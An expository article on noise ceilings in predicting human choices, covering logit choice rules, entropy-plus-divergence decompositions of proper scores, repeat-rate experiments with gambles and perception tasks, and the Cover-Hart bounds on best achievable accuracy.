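# Noise ceilings for predicting human choices from repeated-choice consistency

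## Why human choices can be predicted only up to a limit

A noise ceiling is the highest expected score that any predictor could reach on a given set of human choices, using a given set of information. It is usually below a perfect score because people often answer the same question differently when asked twice. Suppose a woman is offered a choice between a sure £3 and a gamble that pays £1 or £5. She takes the gamble on Monday, but when asked again on Thursday she takes the £3. A model that receives only the question has the same input on both days, so whatever its size, it predicts the same option each time and is right once.

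Psychologists and economists have recorded reversals of this kind for more than seventy years. *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value* (Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn, 2024) reports that when people chose between the same pairs of gambles four times, any two of a person's answers to the same pair agreed 80.7% of the time. *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015) reports that 90% of participants changed their answers to at least some repeated questions, but almost only when neither option was clearly better.

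### Choice probabilities and reward models

A person may not always choose the same option when given the same problem, so the quantity to predict is the choice probability *p*, the chance that they pick option A on that problem. We can think of *p* as the fraction of times they would pick A over a very long run of repeats.

A choice probability can describe how often a person's answers vary without explaining why. Agranov and Ortoleva sort the explanations into three families. A person's preferences may change between occasions, she may have stable preferences but make mistakes, or she may vary her answers on purpose, for instance to hedge. Their data favour deliberate variation, since 71% of participants changed their answers when asked the same question three times in a row, even though they knew it would be repeated. As Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge, this inference assumes that preferences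 stay the same over the three repeats. The cause of the variation matters for prediction only if the predictor's inputs contain information about it, because otherwise the predictor can't distinguish a change of mood from a private coin flip.

A reward model is a model that gives each option a numerical value and predicts choices from those values. To get from values to probabilities it needs a further rule, and the usual one is the logit choice rule, under which the probability of choosing A over B is a logistic function of the difference in their values:

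$$P(\text{A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v_A - v_B)/\sigma}}$$

Here $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the two values and σ sets how noisy the choices are. When the values are equal, the person picks each option with probability one half. As σ shrinks towards zero, the probability of picking the more valuable option approaches one.

Economists can derive this rule without assuming that the person does anything at random. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of methods for inferring preferences from behaviour, presents the derivation. Each option has a value that the observer can model, plus a private shock that only the person sees. The person adds the two and takes the option with the largest total. If the shocks follow a particular bell-like distribution, the Gumbel or type 1 extreme value distribution, the observer's probabilities take exactly the logit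 form. The randomness in the formula may therefore reflect only the observer's ignorance of the shocks.

### Scoring predictions on held-out choices

Researchers score such models on held-out data, which are choices not used to fit the model. Otherwise, a flexible model could memorise the answers, including their noise, and appear to exceed any ceiling. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) fits rewards to the behaviour of 52 people in a pedestrian task. It withholds 8 of the 40 maps that participants shared and computes its scores only on those 8.

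Three scores are common in this literature. Accuracy is the share of held-out choices in which the person chose the option the model rated more likely. Log loss is the average negative log of the probability the model gave to the option chosen, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. Squared error, or the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of A and the choice, coded 1 for A and 0 for B. Lower is better for log loss and squared error, so their "ceiling" is a floor, the smallest expected loss that any predictor could reach.

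Accuracy is the least sensitive of the three measures to the predicted probabilities. If a person picks A with probability 0.7, a model that gives A a probability of 0.51 and one that gives it 0.99 both predict A and are right 70% of the time. Log loss and squared error distinguish the two models because both are strictly proper scoring rules. A scoring rule is strictly proper if stating the true probabilities gives a forecaster a better expected score than stating any others (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*).

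### Splitting the error in two

Let *p* be the true choice probability on some problem and *q* the model's prediction. The person picks A with probability *p*, which costs the model −log *q*, and picks B with probability 1 − *p*, which costs it −log(1 − *q*). Adding and subtracting the terms in log *p* and log(1 − *p*) splits the expected log loss into two parts:

$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q) = H(p) + D(p\,\|\,q)$$

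$$H(p) = -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The first part, *H*(*p*), is the entropy of the choice. It depends on the person alone and reaches its maximum of log 2 (about 0.693 nats) when *p* is one half. The second part is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the model from the true probabilities. It is never negative, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*.

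Squared error splits in the same way, by multiplying out the squares:

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (p-q)^2$$

*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) shows that the expected value of any strictly proper score is an entropy plus a divergence, and both identities are instances of this result. The entropy is the irreducible error, which remains even when every choice probability is known. A better model could remove the divergence, or reducible error, using the same information. For a whole dataset, both terms are averaged across the problems.

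Suppose *p* = 0.7 and an overconfident model predicts *q* = 0.9. Its expected squared error is 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25, the same as that of a model that always predicts one half. Its expected log loss is 0.611 + 0.154 = 0.765 nats, which is worse than the 0.693 from always predicting one half. Yet its accuracy is 70%, the highest possible for a model given only this problem. The same predictions can therefore reach the ceiling on accuracy and still score worse than chance on log loss.

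### Why a raw score cannot grade an inferred reward

A noise ceiling is useful in most prediction problems, but it matters more when the aim is to infer a reward from behaviour, because the inferred reward can be checked only by how well it predicts choices. Rawat and Rust describe a reward function that Google Maps researchers fitted to 110 million trips. Its 360 million parameters capture how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. There is no record of how much a given traveller dislikes hills to compare with the fitted values.

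Even perfect prediction would not identify a unique reward function. The logit rule returns the same probabilities if the same constant is added to $v_A$ and $v_B$, or if both values and σ are doubled. More generally, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that many reward functions can maximise the likelihood of observed preferences equally well, unless the analyst fixes the reward of some reference action beforehand. Held-out choices can test whether the fitted values and the choice rule together miss some regularity in behaviour, but this requires knowing how much regularity there is.

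A model's accuracy alone does not show how close it is to the best possible prediction. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) compares a model that predicts whether a stock will rise with 55% accuracy to one that predicts the movement of the Earth with 55% accuracy. The first would be a striking success and the second a failure. Similarly, 70% accuracy on human choices is the best possible result if the person picks A with probability 0.7 on every problem, but a poor one if she picks her usual option 95% of the time. In their reply to the reviewers of *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior*, Ger, Shahar and Shahar write that even very low predictive accuracy can be the highest any model could achieve when the process behind the data is noisy enough.

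*Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a model has the same error in two cases but can be improved in only one. An outcome is either 0 or 1 and depends on two yes-or-no features, whose four combinations are equally common. The probabilities of a 1 are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1 in the first case, and 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1 in the second. A model that gives both features the same weight predicts 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and its expected squared error is 0.125 in both cases. In the first case, all of this error is irreducible, so the model cannot be improved. In the second, a model with separate weights for the two features lowers the error to 0.045, so 0.08 of the original error was reducible.

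Looking for a better model of the same features is worthwhile when much of the error is reducible, but only new measurements will help when almost none of it is. Fudenberg and colleagues summarize the comparison as a ratio called completeness, which divides a model's improvement over a naive baseline by the largest improvement possible with the same features.

### The ceiling depends on the information allowed

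Everything above depends on the condition "with the same features." In both decompositions, *p* is the probability of A given the features available to the predictor, so changing those features changes both *p* and the entropy.

If two people face the same problem equally often, and one picks A with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.5, the pooled probability of A is 0.7. A predictor given only the problem then has an irreducible squared error of 0.21. For a predictor also told who is choosing, the irreducible error is 0.09 for the first person and 0.25 for the second, which averages 0.17. The difference, 0.04, is the average squared distance between each person's probability and the pooled one. The lowest achievable log loss also falls, from 0.611 to 0.509 nats. The best achievable accuracy stays at 70%, because A is still the best guess for the first person and any guess is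 right half the time for the second. Bröcker proves that, for strictly proper scores, when one forecaster's information includes another's, the better-informed forecaster's best achievable score is at least as good, and the gap equals the average divergence between their two sets of probabilities.

A person's history can matter just as much. If someone strictly alternates between A and B, her choice probability is one half given only the problem and her name, but a predictor that also uses her last answer can be right every time.

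*Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) pooled data from 1,392 people who played a game with two slot machines. In each round, the experimenters dictated the first four plays, and the player then made either one or six free choices. Neural networks predicted the first free choice. The accuracies below compare the three levels of information and are averaged over several network designs.

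| Information the networks received | One free choice | Six free choices |
|---|---|---|
| The current round | 81.1% | 73.1% |
| The current round and the player's identity | 81.9% | 75.9% |
| The current round and earlier rounds | 78.4% | 73.0% |

Knowing the player's identity improved accuracy, mostly in the rounds with six free choices. Adding information from earlier rounds appears to have reduced it. Extra information cannot lower the ceiling, since a predictor can ignore it, so the drop must come from the networks, their training or the different way of dividing the data. These figures are therefore achieved accuracies, and the ceilings may be higher. The test of history was also narrow, because the networks used a summary of the dictated plays from earlier rounds that left out the player's own free choices.

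Other causes were never recorded. Luo and colleagues list gaze, fidgeting, attention and boredom, any of which could affect choices systematically and still be indistinguishable from noise when the network has no data on them. "Irreducible" therefore always means irreducible with the information the network received, and a noise ceiling does not measure how random a person is.

Which information belongs in the ceiling also depends on the analyst's purpose. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) compares a theory of choice with flexible models trained on the features of each problem. The theory captures over 90% of the predictable variation in choices between lotteries and in choices between earlier and later payments, and 70% in choices between options with several attributes. But the benchmark describes one representative decision maker, so these percentages don't measure how well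 the theory predicts differences between people. Neuroscientists who predict brain recordings must also decide what the ceiling includes. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) notes that its ceiling would be lower if only the signals that most subjects share counted as predictable.

### A running example

The calculations that follow use an invented example in which one person faces four kinds of problem equally often. Her probability of choosing A depends only on the kind of problem. The right-hand column gives the difference in value that would produce each probability *p* under the logit choice rule with σ = 1, which is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

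| Kind of problem | Probability of choosing A | Value of A minus value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| Fairly clear | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| Close | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Even | 0.50 | 0 |

A reward model with these four differences would have no reducible error, but it would still regularly mispredict her choices. Her probabilities stay fixed over time and each choice is independent of the earlier ones, so her past answers would not improve predictions already based on the table. Predictions made without information about which kind of problem she faces would be much less accurate.

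## Measuring how often a person repeats a choice

No experiment shows a choice probability directly, but an experimenter can put the same problem to a person twice and check whether the two answers match. The repeat rate, *c*, is the share of repeated problems on which they do. If she picks A with probability *p* both times, and her second answer does not depend on her first, she picks A twice with probability *p*² and B twice with probability (1 − *p*)². The expected repeat rate on that problem is therefore

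$$c = p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 1 - 2p(1-p)$$

The person in the running example has a repeat rate of 90.5% on the clear problems, 68% on the fairly clear ones, 52% on the close ones and 50% on the even ones, or 65.1% overall. The ceiling on accuracy is usually higher than the repeat rate, because a predictor can always name her more likely answer, while she sometimes gives the other one.

Researchers have repeated choices since the earliest laboratory studies of preferences. In *An Experimental Measurement of Utility*, Mosteller and Nogee (1951) offered people the same bet several times to find the proportion of times they accepted it, according to *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method* (1964). O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* that economists most often credit that experiment with the observation that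 measured preferences are noisy.

### Designing the repeats

The repeated problems should be a random sample of the problems on which the model will be tested. In the running example, repeating only the clear and fairly clear problems would give a rate of 79%, while repeating only the close and even problems would give 51%. Real gambles show the same pattern. In the first of two experiments by Spicer and colleagues, answers matched more often when the two gambles differed more in expected value, the average payoff weighted by probability.

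In *Limits on Predictability of Risky Choice Behavior*, Sifar and Srivastava randomly divided 60 problems into four sets of 15, separately for each participant. Participants answered sets A and B in the first week, A and C in the second, and B and D in the third. Each session had 30 problems, and in the second and third weeks the repeated problems were mixed with new ones.

Two presentations of each problem are enough to estimate an average repeat rate *c*. With *n* repeated problems, the standard error is about √(*c*(1 − *c*)/*n*), so at a true rate of 65% it takes roughly 570 repeated problems to reduce it to two percentage points. Few people will answer that many, so researchers pool participants, which makes the true error somewhat larger than the formula gives because one person's answers resemble each other. Two presentations give very little information about any single problem, because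 the observed share of A can only be 0, one half or 1. Estimating one choice probability with a standard error of 0.1 can take 25 presentations. An experimenter with a fixed number of trials therefore has to choose between many problems shown twice and a few problems shown many times.

The gap between presentations involves a similar trade-off, since a long gap weakens memory but gives preferences time to change. Sifar and Srivastava left at least a week. Wilcox (2024), in *Conditional Independence in a Binary Choice Experiment*, used a single session of 100 choices between lotteries. Twelve target pairs appeared once in the first half and again exactly fifty trials later, with filler pairs around them and a short survey between the halves. Wilcox assumes that the first answers no longer influence the second at that distance. The survey was included to make this more plausible, but the experiment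 does not test it.

Neighbouring problems can influence a choice. If both rounds use the same order, the same neighbours could influence both answers in the same way and raise the repeat rate. Spicer and colleagues tested this by showing each participant some rounds in matching orders and others in different orders. Matching the order made no difference in either experiment, so shuffling seems to have little effect on the repeat rate for gambles of this kind.

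The repeat rate can also depend on where the options appear on the screen. A participant who always presses the left-hand key has a repeat rate of 100% if the options stay in place, 0% if they swap sides, and 50% if a computer places them at random each time. Random placement is appropriate when the model will not receive screen position as an input. If the model will receive it, the options should stay in the same positions on each repeat, because otherwise the experimenter counts predictable behaviour as noise.

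Studies often take two further precautions. Spicer and colleagues withheld the outcomes of the gambles until the end, because a win or loss between two presentations of the same pair could change the second answer. They also included a few pairs in which one gamble was plainly better, and excluded participants who did not reliably choose it. Excluding them removes people who press keys at random, but it also raises the repeat rate, so the ceiling applies only to a model tested on the same filtered group.

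The repeats should also use the same response format as the choices the model predicts. O'Donoghue and colleagues compare binary choices, in which people pick one of two options, with valuations, in which people state the amount that would make two options equally good. They see no reason to expect the same noise in both formats, and the noise does seem to differ in their data.

### Repeat rates for choices between gambles

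Spicer and colleagues report their own rates alongside those from two earlier experiments that used related sets of gambles.

| Experiment | Repeats | Matching answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hey's 2001 experiment | Five rounds, comparing adjacent rounds only | 89.8% |
| Spicer and colleagues, first experiment | Four rounds in one session | 80.7% |
| Glöckner and Pachur's 2012 experiment | One repetition | 79% |
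| Spicer and colleagues, second experiment | Twelve rounds over three days within a week | 76.0% |

Hey's figure is the highest partly because he compared only adjacent rounds. In the first experiment by Spicer and colleagues, each additional round of separation cut the odds of a match by about 16%. By that estimate, counting only adjacent rounds would raise their 80.7% to about 82%. The rest of the gap must come from other differences, including a larger set of gambles and Hey's use of segmented circles to show probabilities, where Spicer and colleagues used fractions.

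Sifar and Srivastava report agreement in a different unit, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed repeat rate, and $p_e$ is the repeat rate expected if the person chose the risky option with the same overall frequency but without regard to the problem. Kappa is 0 when $p_o = p_e$ and 1 when the person's answers always match.

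When 58 participants chose between gambles described in words and numbers, the median kappa was 0.25 for both sets of repeats. That corresponds to a repeat rate of 62.5% for a participant who takes the risky option half the time and 68.5% for one who takes it 30% of the time. Both rates are well below those in the table, but the repeats came at least a week later and the problems were harder, since the risky and safe options had matched expected values.

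Comparing kappas across studies requires the base rates. Suppose A is always the risky option in the running example. The person then chooses A on 71% of trials, and her repeat rate of 65.1% gives a kappa of 0.15. If A is the risky option on only half of the problems of each kind, the same behaviour gives a kappa of 0.30. Her choices are equally predictable in both cases, so a ceiling calculation should start from the repeat rate rather than kappa.

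### What raises the rate and what lowers it

The formula for *c* assumes that *p* stays fixed and that the second answer is independent of the first. If either assumption fails, the measured rate depends on more than the choice probabilities.

Memory raises the measured repeat rate. If the person in the running example remembers and copies her first answer on one repeat in five, her rate goes from 65.1% to 72.1%, even though her preferences are no firmer. A ceiling based on this rate would be too high, so a model that fully captured her preferences would seem incomplete.

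A mood that lasts through a session also raises the rate. Suppose her probability of choosing A on a close problem is 0.8 on half of days and 0.4 on the others. Her choices match 60% of the time when the problem is presented twice on the same day, and 52% of the time when it is presented on two unrelated days. The higher figure is appropriate only for a model that takes her mood as an input or can estimate it from her other answers that day. In practice the effect may be small for gambles. In their three-day experiment, Spicer and colleagues found that answers from the same session matched no more often than answers from different sessions, after controlling for the number of rounds in between. Their Bayes factor favoured no difference by more than 100 to 1.

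Changing preferences lower the rate. If her choice probability is $p_1$ at the first presentation and $p_2$ at the second, the expected rate is

$$p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

which falls short of the average rate for two fixed probabilities, $p_1$ and $p_2$, by exactly $(p_1-p_2)^2$. A move from 0.8 to 0.6 costs four percentage points, and a move of 0.05 costs only a quarter of a point. Small shifts therefore do little damage.

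There is some evidence of such shifts. Wilcox cites several experiments from the 1990s in which people grew more cautious as the trials went on. In the first experiment by Spicer and colleagues, participants also moved towards the gamble with the smaller chance of the worst outcome, by about 2.2 percentage points per round. If every choice probability moved by that amount, the repeat rate between the first and fourth rounds would fall by less than half a percentage point. Wilcox's 204 participants showed no detectable drift: their share of risky choices changed by an average of 0.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.9. But large changes in opposite directions could average out to near zero and still lower the repeat rate.

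Learning also lowers the repeat rate, mostly at the start. In both experiments by Spicer and colleagues, answers became more consistent with experience, and in the first, answers matched least often when one of them came from the opening round. Participants did not get better at choosing, since they picked the gamble with the higher expected value less often as the first experiment went on. Fatigue instead makes answers less consistent over time. If a tired participant presses a random key on a tenth of second presentations, a repeat rate of 65.1% drops to 63.6%.

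It's often hard to tell whether people are gradually forgetting their first answers or gradually changing their preferences. In both experiments by Spicer and colleagues, matches became rarer as the distance between repeats grew, which we would expect in either case. Forgetting would mean that the match rates at short distances are too high, whereas changing preferences would mean that the rates at long distances are too low.

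Deliberate randomising is a different problem, because the behaviour may be stable. A person who deliberately picks at random, with equal odds, whenever two gambles seem equally good will have a repeat rate of 50% on those problems this year and next, the same as someone who can't make up her mind. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen ask whether randomising is a trait, so that a person who mixes her answers in one domain also tends to do so in others. If it were, her behaviour in one task would help to predict how variable she is in another, though not which option she will pick on a given trial.

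Randomising distorts the measurement more when people know that a problem will come up again, as they did in the experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva, because they can then spread their answers on purpose. For example, someone who sees a problem three times in a row might always give two As and one B, in random order. She chooses A with probability two thirds, which would give a repeat rate of 56% if her answers were independent. But only one of the three pairs of answers matches, so the measured rate is 33%. Independent answers with a fixed *p* cannot produce an expected rate below 50%, so a rate reliably below that level suggests that people are alternating. Disguising the repeats and spacing them widely avoids most of this problem.

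### Running identical trials twice

Perception researchers have a stricter version of the repeat design, called the double-pass or two-pass method. It suits tasks in which the stimulus contains random noise, such as a faint disc hidden in visual static. Murray, Patel and Yee (2015) describe the procedure in *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making*. An observer decides which of two signals is present on each of a series of trials. She then sees the series again, with the same signals in the same samples of static, usually without knowing that it is a repeat. The experimenter records the proportion of answers that were correct and the proportion that matched between the two passes.

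The usual model treats each decision as depending on a sum, *D* = *E* + *I*. The external part *E* comes from the stimulus and is the same on both passes. The internal part *I* comes from the observer and is drawn anew on each pass. The aim is to estimate the ratio of internal to external noise.

Estimating internal noise requires both the proportion of correct answers and the proportion of matching answers, because a strong signal produces matches by making both answers correct. Suppose an observer is right 75% of the time. If all her errors came from internal noise, her answers would match on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of trials. If she had no internal noise, they would always match, because the same external noise would lead her to the same mistakes. With equal amounts of internal and external noise, the model gives a match rate of about 74%.

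Murray and colleagues used the method to test a theory called posterior probability matching, under which someone who thinks A is 70% likely to be correct chooses A 70% of the time. (This is the logit choice rule applied to the log odds, with σ = 1.) For any given proportion of correct answers, the theory predicts that people repeat their choices less often than they would under the standard model, in which the observer always picks the more likely answer and all the randomness is in *D*. Three practised observers repeated their choices more often than the theory predicts. Evidence from a larger group of novices also counted against the theory but was weaker, so Murray and colleagues leave open that novices might match probabilities.

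Preferences have no correct answers, so an experimenter who repeats gambles can use only the match rate. But the double-pass method is still a useful standard for what counts as a repeat, because the second trial reproduces everything the observer saw in the first.

### Input that nobody recorded

Many choice experiments fall short of that standard, and Sifar and Srivastava show how much this can matter. In their second experiment, 47 participants saw two buttons instead of descriptions of the gambles. One button was for the safe option and the other for the risky option, and each click showed one outcome drawn at random from that option. Participants could click as often as they liked at no cost before making one choice that counted. The three-week schedule was the same as before.

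Median kappa was 0.40 for the problems repeated in the second week and 0.32 for those repeated in the third. By the usual interpretation of kappa, these participants were only moderately consistent. However, a participant who repeated a problem usually saw different outcomes, because her clicks produced a new set each time, so a gamble that had looked good in the first week might look poor in the second.

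Sifar and Srivastava therefore selected the repeats in which the participant had observed nearly the same difference in average payoff between the two options on both occasions, to within 5% of the smallest payoff in the dataset. Among these repeats, kappa rose to 0.73 and 0.78. For someone who chooses the risky option half the time, this raises the repeat rate from 66–70% to 87–89%. Much of the apparent noise was a response to observed payoffs that the problem description left out.

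Some of the extra consistency could come from easier choices rather than from the matching itself, because nobody assigned the matching samples at random. Samples may be most likely to match when a rare outcome fails to appear on either occasion, and one option may then look clearly better both times. Either way, the ceiling in this experiment is much higher for a model that receives the observed outcomes as well as the payoffs and probabilities. Sifar and Srivastava's baseline model ignores what each participant saw, and its kappa with that participant's choices was only 0.23.

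In a parallel case from perception research, the missing input was in the stimulus. In *Stochastic Motion Stimuli Influence Perceptual Choices in Human Participants*, Fard, Bitzer and colleagues (2022) asked 44 people whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right. On 240 of the 800 trials the dots moved at random, and researchers have generally assumed that such displays contain no information about the answer. Unknown to the participants, these trials consisted of 12 fixed patterns shown 20 times each.

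If the patterns were uninformative, a participant's answers to any one of them should have followed her general preference for left or right. In more than 20% of participant-pattern combinations, the answers leaned significantly to one side, and for 5 of the 12 patterns most participants leaned the same way. These shares overstate the effect in ordinary use, because Fard and colleagues had chosen half of the patterns for producing consistent answers in a pilot study. They estimate that about one random pattern in five would do the same. A model that counted briefly aligned dots explained the choices better than one that treated every pattern as uninformative, but the evidence is only suggestive, because the probability that it was the better model across participants was 76%.

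### Separating noise from systematic bias

Repeats can also show whether people's mistakes are random or systematic, even when nobody knows what the systematic mistakes are. Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (*Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, 2016) showed participants rapid sequences of 2 to 16 tilted patterns, called cards, and asked which of two or three decks the cards had come from. Each deck favoured a different tilt, so every card was weak evidence. Participants did worse than the best strategy, which is to add up the evidence from all the cards and pick the deck with the largest total.

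Drugowitsch and colleagues considered three possible sources of the errors. People might misperceive the tilts, weigh and add the evidence badly, or choose carelessly at the end. Careless choice should add the same variability however many cards there are, but the measured variability grew with the length of the sequence. Misperception could explain this growth only if people misjudged tilts by about 19 degrees or more, and a separate test measured their threshold at 2.4 degrees. A model that included all three sources attributed 89% of the excess variability in one experiment, and 96% in another, to the weighing and adding of evidence, which the researchers call inference.

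That left open whether the faulty inference was systematic. Someone who always gives too much weight to the last few cards will make the same mistake whenever she sees the same sequence, but someone whose mental arithmetic is imprecise will make mistakes that vary. In a third experiment, which had 18 participants in the analysis, Drugowitsch and colleagues showed every sequence twice without telling the participants, none of whom reported noticing. The researchers fitted a model in which each card contributes the sum of the correct evidence, a bias that is the same both times, and a random error that is new each time. The more often a participant's two answers match beyond what the evidence explains, the larger the estimated bias.

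Stable biases accounted for 33% of the shortfall from the best strategy with two decks and 37% with three. The rest was random, and nearly all of that randomness arose in inference. This calculation captures any bias that stays the same between the two showings, including biases the experimenters haven't thought of. The biases they could name, such as extra weight on recent cards and on tilts near the vertical or horizontal, explained 72% of the shortfall due to stable biases with two decks but only 46% with three.

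In any repeat design, slow changes in strategy could be mistaken for random error. Drugowitsch and colleagues found no sign of this. The split was similar in the two halves of the experiment, and whether repeats were close together or far apart. Accuracy was also stable, which counts against learning and fatigue.

The two-thirds figure is a share of people's departures from the best strategy, so it does not mean that two thirds of their choices were unpredictable. It also cannot be applied directly to preferences, which have no best strategy to depart from. The treatment of stable biases does apply to preferences. Someone who consistently overweights small chances of a large prize will do so at both presentations, so her bias makes her answers more likely to match and counts as structure that a reward model could learn.

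## From the repeat rate to the best achievable accuracy

With two options, the repeat rate narrows the best achievable accuracy to a band at most 12.5 percentage points wide. Copying a person's previous answer to a problem is right as often as she repeats herself. Predicting the option she picks more often is right with probability max(*p*, 1 − *p*), where *p* is her probability of choosing one of the two options. The average of max(*p*, 1 − *p*) over all problems is the ceiling for a predictor given only the problem and her identity.

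### Deriving the band

Let *s* = |2*p* − 1| be the strength of her preference on a problem. It is 0 when she is equally likely to pick either option and 1 when she always picks the same one. The best possible accuracy on that problem is (1 + *s*)/2, and the expected repeat rate is (1 + *s*²)/2. Averaging over problems, with a bar for each average, gives the best overall accuracy *a* and the overall repeat rate *c*:

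$$a = \frac{1+\bar{s}}{2} \qquad\qquad c = \frac{1+\overline{s^2}}{2}$$

Because *s* is never more than 1, *s*² is never more than *s*, so *c* cannot exceed *a*. And because the average of some squares is at least the square of their average, the average of *s* cannot exceed √(2*c* − 1). Together these give

$$c \;\le\; a \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2c-1}}{2}$$

Neri and Levi (2006) introduced this band to vision research in *Receptive versus perceptive fields from the reverse-correlation viewpoint*. The inequality itself is older. Cover and Hart (1967) proved it in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*, which analyses a method that labels a new case by copying the label of the most similar stored case. With unlimited data, the most similar case is effectively identical to the new one, so copying its label is like predicting a person's second answer from her first. The method's error rate is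 then 1 − *c*, and the lowest possible error rate is 1 − *a*. Cover and Hart showed that

$$1-a \;\le\; 1-c \;\le\; 2a(1-a)$$

Solving the right-hand inequality for *a* gives the upper end of the band. Their result also implies that the best predictor makes at least half as many errors as someone who copies the previous answer.

In the running example, the strengths of preference are 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. Their squares average 0.3025, so the repeat rate is 65.1% and the band runs from 65.1% to 77.5%. The strengths average 0.425, so the true ceiling is 71.25%, roughly in the middle of the band.

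The band runs from 80.7% to 89.2% for the first experiment by Spicer and colleagues, where 80.7% of answers matched. It runs from 62.5% to 75% for a repeat rate of 62.5%, which is equivalent to the median kappa in Sifar and Srivastava's first experiment. The band is widest at this rate, and its width shrinks to zero as the repeat rate approaches 50% or 100%.

All of this assumes independent answers and a fixed *p*, so anything that distorts the repeat rate also shifts the band.

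### Where in the band the ceiling lies

The ceiling is lowest when the person is either certain or completely indifferent on every problem. A repeat rate of 65.1% would then mean that she always repeats her choice on 30% of the problems and chooses at random on the other 70%. The ceiling is highest when her preference is equally strong on every problem. She would then pick her usual option 77.5% of the time on each problem, though that option could be A on some problems and B on others.

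Between these extremes, the ceiling depends on how much the strength of preference varies. If *v* is the variance of *s* across problems, then

$$a = \frac{1+\sqrt{2c-1-v}}{2}$$

Estimating *v* takes more than two presentations of each problem, or some assumption about how choice probabilities are distributed.

Interpreting Cohen's kappa as the share of a person's answers that are fixed requires such an assumption. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, prove that if one respondent copies another's answers with some fixed probability, and otherwise answers at random with the same overall frequencies, kappa equals the probability of copying. Similarly, if 30% of a person's answers were fixed and the rest were random, kappa between her two sets of answers would be 0.30, and the ceiling would be at the lower end of the band. But a person with equally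 strong, moderate preferences on every problem can produce the same kappa, and her choices are much more predictable.

An analyst can often narrow the band by dividing the problems into groups, calculating the upper end for each group, and averaging the results. Suppose the clear and fairly clear problems in the running example form one group, and the close and even problems form another. The groups' repeat rates are 79.25% and 51%, which give upper ends of 88.2% and 57.1%. The average is 72.7%, much closer to the true ceiling of 71.25% than the original 77.5%. This works because strengths of preference vary less within each group than across the whole set. The analyst should choose the groups without looking at which answers matched, for instance by the difference in expected value between two gambles. The groups also need to be large, because random error in a small group's repeat rate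 lowers the calculated upper end on average, sometimes below the true ceiling.

The lower end of the band applies to a model only if its inputs distinguish between people as well as the within-person repeats do. Suppose half of people always choose A on some problem and the other half always choose B. Everyone has a repeat rate of 100%, but a model given only the problem cannot be right more than half the time. The upper end still holds for that model, since removing information cannot raise the ceiling.

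### More than two options

With *K* options, the expected repeat rate on a problem is the sum of the squared choice probabilities, and the best accuracy is the largest of those probabilities. The lower end of the band is still *c*. To find the upper end, fix the probability of the favourite option and ask how low the repeat rate could be. It is lowest when the other options share the remaining probability equally. Solving for the favourite's probability gives

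$$c \;\le\; a \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{(K-1)(Kc-1)}}{K}$$

Cover and Hart proved the corresponding inequality for any number of classes, and with two options it reduces to the earlier formula. With five options, a repeat rate of 65.1% allows a best accuracy of up to 80.1%, compared with 77.5% for two. When a person's less likely answers are spread over more options, they match each other less often, so the same repeat rate allows the most likely answer to have a higher probability.

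The best achievable accuracy never exceeds √*c*, however many options there are, because the square of the favourite's probability is one term in the repeat rate, *c*. This bound is convenient for surveys whose questions have different numbers of answers. If people repeat 80% of their answers, no model can be right on more than 89.4% of them on average.

### Two tests against double-pass data

*The Elementary Operations of Human Vision Are Not Reducible to Template-Matching* (Neri, 2015) used the band to judge models of how people detect a faint striped patch. On each trial, observers saw two brief images covered in visual noise and chose the one that contained the patch. In some blocks of 100 trials, the second 50 repeated the first 50 in a different order. Neri compared how often each observer gave the same answer both times a trial was shown to how often a model gave the same answer as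 the observer.

The first model, a template matcher, multiplies each image by a template point by point, sums the results, and picks the image with the larger total. Neri estimated the templates from the observers' own answers, with a separate template for each of four kinds of noise. Across observers and conditions, the model's agreement with people was reliably above the lower end of the band and reliably below the upper end, but not detectably different from the midpoint.

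The template matcher therefore predicted an observer's answers better than her own answers from the other pass did. Whether it reached the ceiling depends on where the ceiling was in the band. Neri argues that the ceiling for human vision probably lies between the band's two ends, but acknowledges that it could be at the upper end, in which case the model could be improved.

A calculation with the standard double-pass model from the previous section supports a ceiling between the ends of the band. For an observer who is right 75% of the time and has equal amounts of internal and external noise, the band runs from the repeat rate of 74.1% to 84.7%. The best achievable accuracy at predicting her answers is 81.2%, slightly above the midpoint of 79.4%. The ceiling's position within the band would change with the amount of internal noise and the difficulty of the task.

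Neri's second model adds a gain control, which divides the template's output by a measure of the overall response to vertical and horizontal stripes. Its agreement with observers was also inside the band and close to the midpoint. Neri fitted none of its parameters to the answers, so overfitting cannot explain this agreement. However, the gain-control model could reproduce how observers weighted the images across all four kinds of noise, which no single template could do. A model can therefore predict well enough to fall inside the band without correctly describing the process behind the choices.

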